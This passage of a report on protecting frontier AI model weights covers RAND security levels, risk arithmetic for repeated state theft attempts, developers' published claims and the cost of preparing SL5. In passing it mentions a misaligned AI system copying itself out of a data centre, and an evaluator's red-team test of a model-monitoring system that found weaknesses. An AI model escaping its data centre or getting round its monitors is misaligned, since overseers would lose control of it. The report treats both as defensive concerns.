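Thiergart and colleagues are more cautious because their standard also covers training and research. They aim to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029 but are unsure whether suitable chips will be available in time. They want developers to screen all incoming data for material designed to corrupt a model, but consider today's methods inadequate against sophisticated attackers.

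Some of the hardware may not be in wide use yet either. In *AI Security Priorities* by Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and elsewhere ranked what the field most needs. Chips that protect data during use came fourth in importance, and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights came eighth.

There is no finished official standard for SL5. NIST's draft SP 800-239, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), covers only the computing environment and leaves the building, power and cooling, supply chain and staff to a related initiative. A developer could therefore follow the whole draft and still have no defence against a bribed employee or a tampered cooling system. According to the law firm Wiley's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), the draft recommends continuous checks on users and devices,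 chips that protect data during use, and human approval for critical operations. It is voluntary for private companies, though Wiley expects that it could later be included in government contracts.

### Counting operations

A safety case also has to state how many operations the security must withstand, because RAND's scores apply to a single operation. If each operation has a 1% chance of stealing the weights, the chance that at least one of 20 independent operations succeeds is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. Four states that each try once a year would reach 20 operations in five years.

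| Chance that one operation succeeds | 5 operations | 20 operations | 100 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.2% | 1% | 5% |
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 10% | 41% | 88% | Over 99% |

To keep the total risk from 20 operations at 1%, the developer would have to reduce each operation's chance of success to about 0.05%. RAND's definitions refer to stopping "most" operations, which can still leave a high risk of theft. In the bottom row, a system that stops nine out of ten standard state operations would probably lose its weights within seven attempts.

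A state can also run many small operations instead of one large one. One OC5 operation may cost $1 billion, which would also pay for 100 OC4 operations at $10 million each. If the OC5 operation had a 50% chance of success and each OC4 operation had a 1% chance, the 100 smaller operations would have a 63% chance of at least one success. A developer that considered only the largest single operation would in this case underestimate the state's chance of success.

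Real operations aren't fully independent. If all 20 depend on the same software flaw and the developer has fixed it, all 20 fail, so the total risk may be well below 18%. It may be higher than 18% if the attacker learns from failures that the developer never notices. Good detection therefore helps by stopping the current operation and making the next one harder.

A complete claim might be that, over five years, there is at most a 1% chance that any of 20 operations costing up to $10 million each will steal the weights. A reviewer can question each of those numbers, which a bare claim of "SL4 security" leaves out.

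### What developers claim today

Anthropic has been the most specific about which attackers its security should stop from stealing its model weights. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) summarises its latest account. Its ASL-3 protections still exclude sophisticated insiders and the most capable states, and Anthropic adds that no leading developer can currently stop such attackers. Despite the shared number, ASL-3 is therefore meant to provide less protection than RAND's SL3, which covers insiders.

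Anthropic lists ten controls, including limits on outgoing data, two-person approval for access to weights, and a rule that only approved programs can run. It withheld caveats about six of them from the public version and didn't say which six. That may be sensible, since the caveats could help a thief, but it means outsiders can't judge how well the controls work.

The company expects protecting model weights to get harder, because it is adding computing sites run by providers whose security varies and because attackers are improving faster than defences. It also expects that blocking distillation and other ways of getting a model's abilities will make stealing the weights more attractive.

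Other developers have published less. Google DeepMind's framework recommends security levels, but that isn't evidence that the company has reached them. RAND's July 2026 report on algorithmic secrets suggests that most leading developers might already follow practices close to those at the lower levels. But *Security*, an undated talk published by FAR.AI, mentions that developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' laptops. That falls short of SL2, which requires keeping weights only on servers.

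No independent assessment of a leading developer against RAND's levels appears to be public. The closest thing is a test of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal use of its models, which did not cover the theft of weights. A member of METR, an independent evaluator, spent three weeks attacking the system and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

Assessors also lack an agreed method. FAI finds that the most widely used security standards were not designed for AI training, so developers have to improvise. Gekker and colleagues ranked ways to audit AI companies seventh in importance. Three of these researchers work for Irregular, which sells such audits, but they disclosed this, and RAND had independent reviewers check whether their employment had influenced the recommendations.

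A 2026 incident shows why self-reports aren't enough. Contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to use its models, including Mythos Preview, without permission. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, they had access for several weeks before an outsider tipped off the company, which cut them off within 90 minutes. Nobody took any weights, but Anthropic learned of the problem from someone else, so the absence of a known theft is weak evidence that none has happened.

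### Should developers assume OC5?

People who want developers to prepare for OC5 attackers emphasise that a theft cannot be undone. The potential loss also grows as models improve. Thiergart and colleagues consider a company close to automating AI research, whose model could help a rival state build even better models.

Preparation also takes a long time. If suitable buildings and chips take three years, a developer that waits until it has a dangerous model will leave it exposed for that long. IAPS says that building security in from the start is also simpler and cheaper than adding it later. Many of the same measures would make it harder for a misaligned AI system to copy itself out of the data centre, although the draft standard does not yet include defences designed for that case.

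Opponents can reply that the sacrifice may achieve little. Some of RAND's experts thought that nothing could seriously hinder an OC5 operation, and RAND notes that even US intelligence agencies have suffered severe breaches. This is a reason to doubt any promise of complete protection, but SL5 could still be useful. If better security cut a state's chance of success from 80% to 40% per operation, the state would still be a serious threat, but it would need four independent operations to have more than an 80% chance of succeeding at least once.

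A more practical objection is the dependence on government. Companies may need government help to vet staff properly, and the best network encryption equipment is available only to the government and its contractors. Nevo proposes that the government own the full-scale SL5 sites and run them with private partners. Developers can't arrange any of this alone, and some may not want a government to have so much control over their most valuable asset.

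The leaders and experts surveyed by Gekker and colleagues rated a national strategy for deterring states from stealing or sabotaging AI as most important. Deterrence makes states less willing to attack, so a developer could use it in its safety case alongside SL5, which makes attacks harder. The developer would need evidence that the threat of retaliation discourages the states it fears.

The most difficult objection concerns rivals. Nevo, who favours SL5, concedes that a company that invests heavily in security alone will be at a disadvantage. A state can also steal an equally good model from a less careful company. Suppose that three developers have similar models, that a state tries to rob all three, and that SL5 cuts its chance of success against each from 30% to 5%:

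| Developers at SL5 | Chance that the state steals at least one model |
|---|---|
| None | 66% |
| One | 53% |
| Two | 37% |
| All three | 14% |

The first developer to adopt SL5 reduces the overall risk by about 12 percentage points and the last by about 23, although each pays the same price. This supports Anthropic's argument that the problem requires collective action. But even the first developer reduces the risk, and a developer whose model is well ahead of the others reduces it much more, so these figures do not support doing nothing.

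Companies also have reason to spend too little because, as Nevo points out, they bear only a fraction of the harm from a theft. A company that stands to lose $5 billion won't willingly spend $10 billion on security, even if the theft would cost the whole country $100 billion. If the country wants protection at that level, it will probably have to pay for some of it or require it by law.

### Preparing SL5 without switching it on

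As a compromise, Nevo and the Task Force both propose that developers and governments prepare the slowest parts now, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting, but accept the full restrictions only when a model justifies them. The draft standard aims to let a developer put SL5 in place within six months of deciding to. The SL5 Task Force's mission statement, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, gives a range of three to six months.

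In an example with invented numbers, adopting SL5 immediately costs $10 billion, including lost research time. Preparing for it costs $2 billion, and switching it on later costs another $9 billion. If there is a 40% chance that the developer will need SL5, the expected cost of preparing first is 2 + 0.4 × 9 = $5.6 billion, which is $4.4 billion less than adopting SL5 immediately.

A developer has to weigh the saving against six months of exposure. If a state has a 2% chance of stealing the model each month until SL5 is running, its chance over six months is about 11%. With a 40% chance of needing SL5, the expected loss is about 4.6% of the harm from a theft. Preparing is therefore cheaper than adopting SL5 at once only if a theft would cost less than about $96 billion. A developer that counts only its own losses may prefer to wait even when acting immediately would be better for the public.

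The plan also depends on someone deciding to switch SL5 on in time, and a developer that would have to slow its research has a reason to delay. The developer could reduce this conflict of interest by publishing the trigger in advance and letting an outside body judge whether a model has reached it.

Applying SL5 only after tests reveal a model's abilities may be too late, because most advanced intruders stay hidden for years, according to RAND. A state already inside the developer's network could copy the weights as soon as training ends, or take a partly trained version. The trigger for SL5 should therefore be a forecast of the next model's abilities, made at least six months before its training begins. This will be difficult by the Task Force's own estimate, since it expects AI on the current path to reach its thresholds for automating AI research before anyone achieves SL5.
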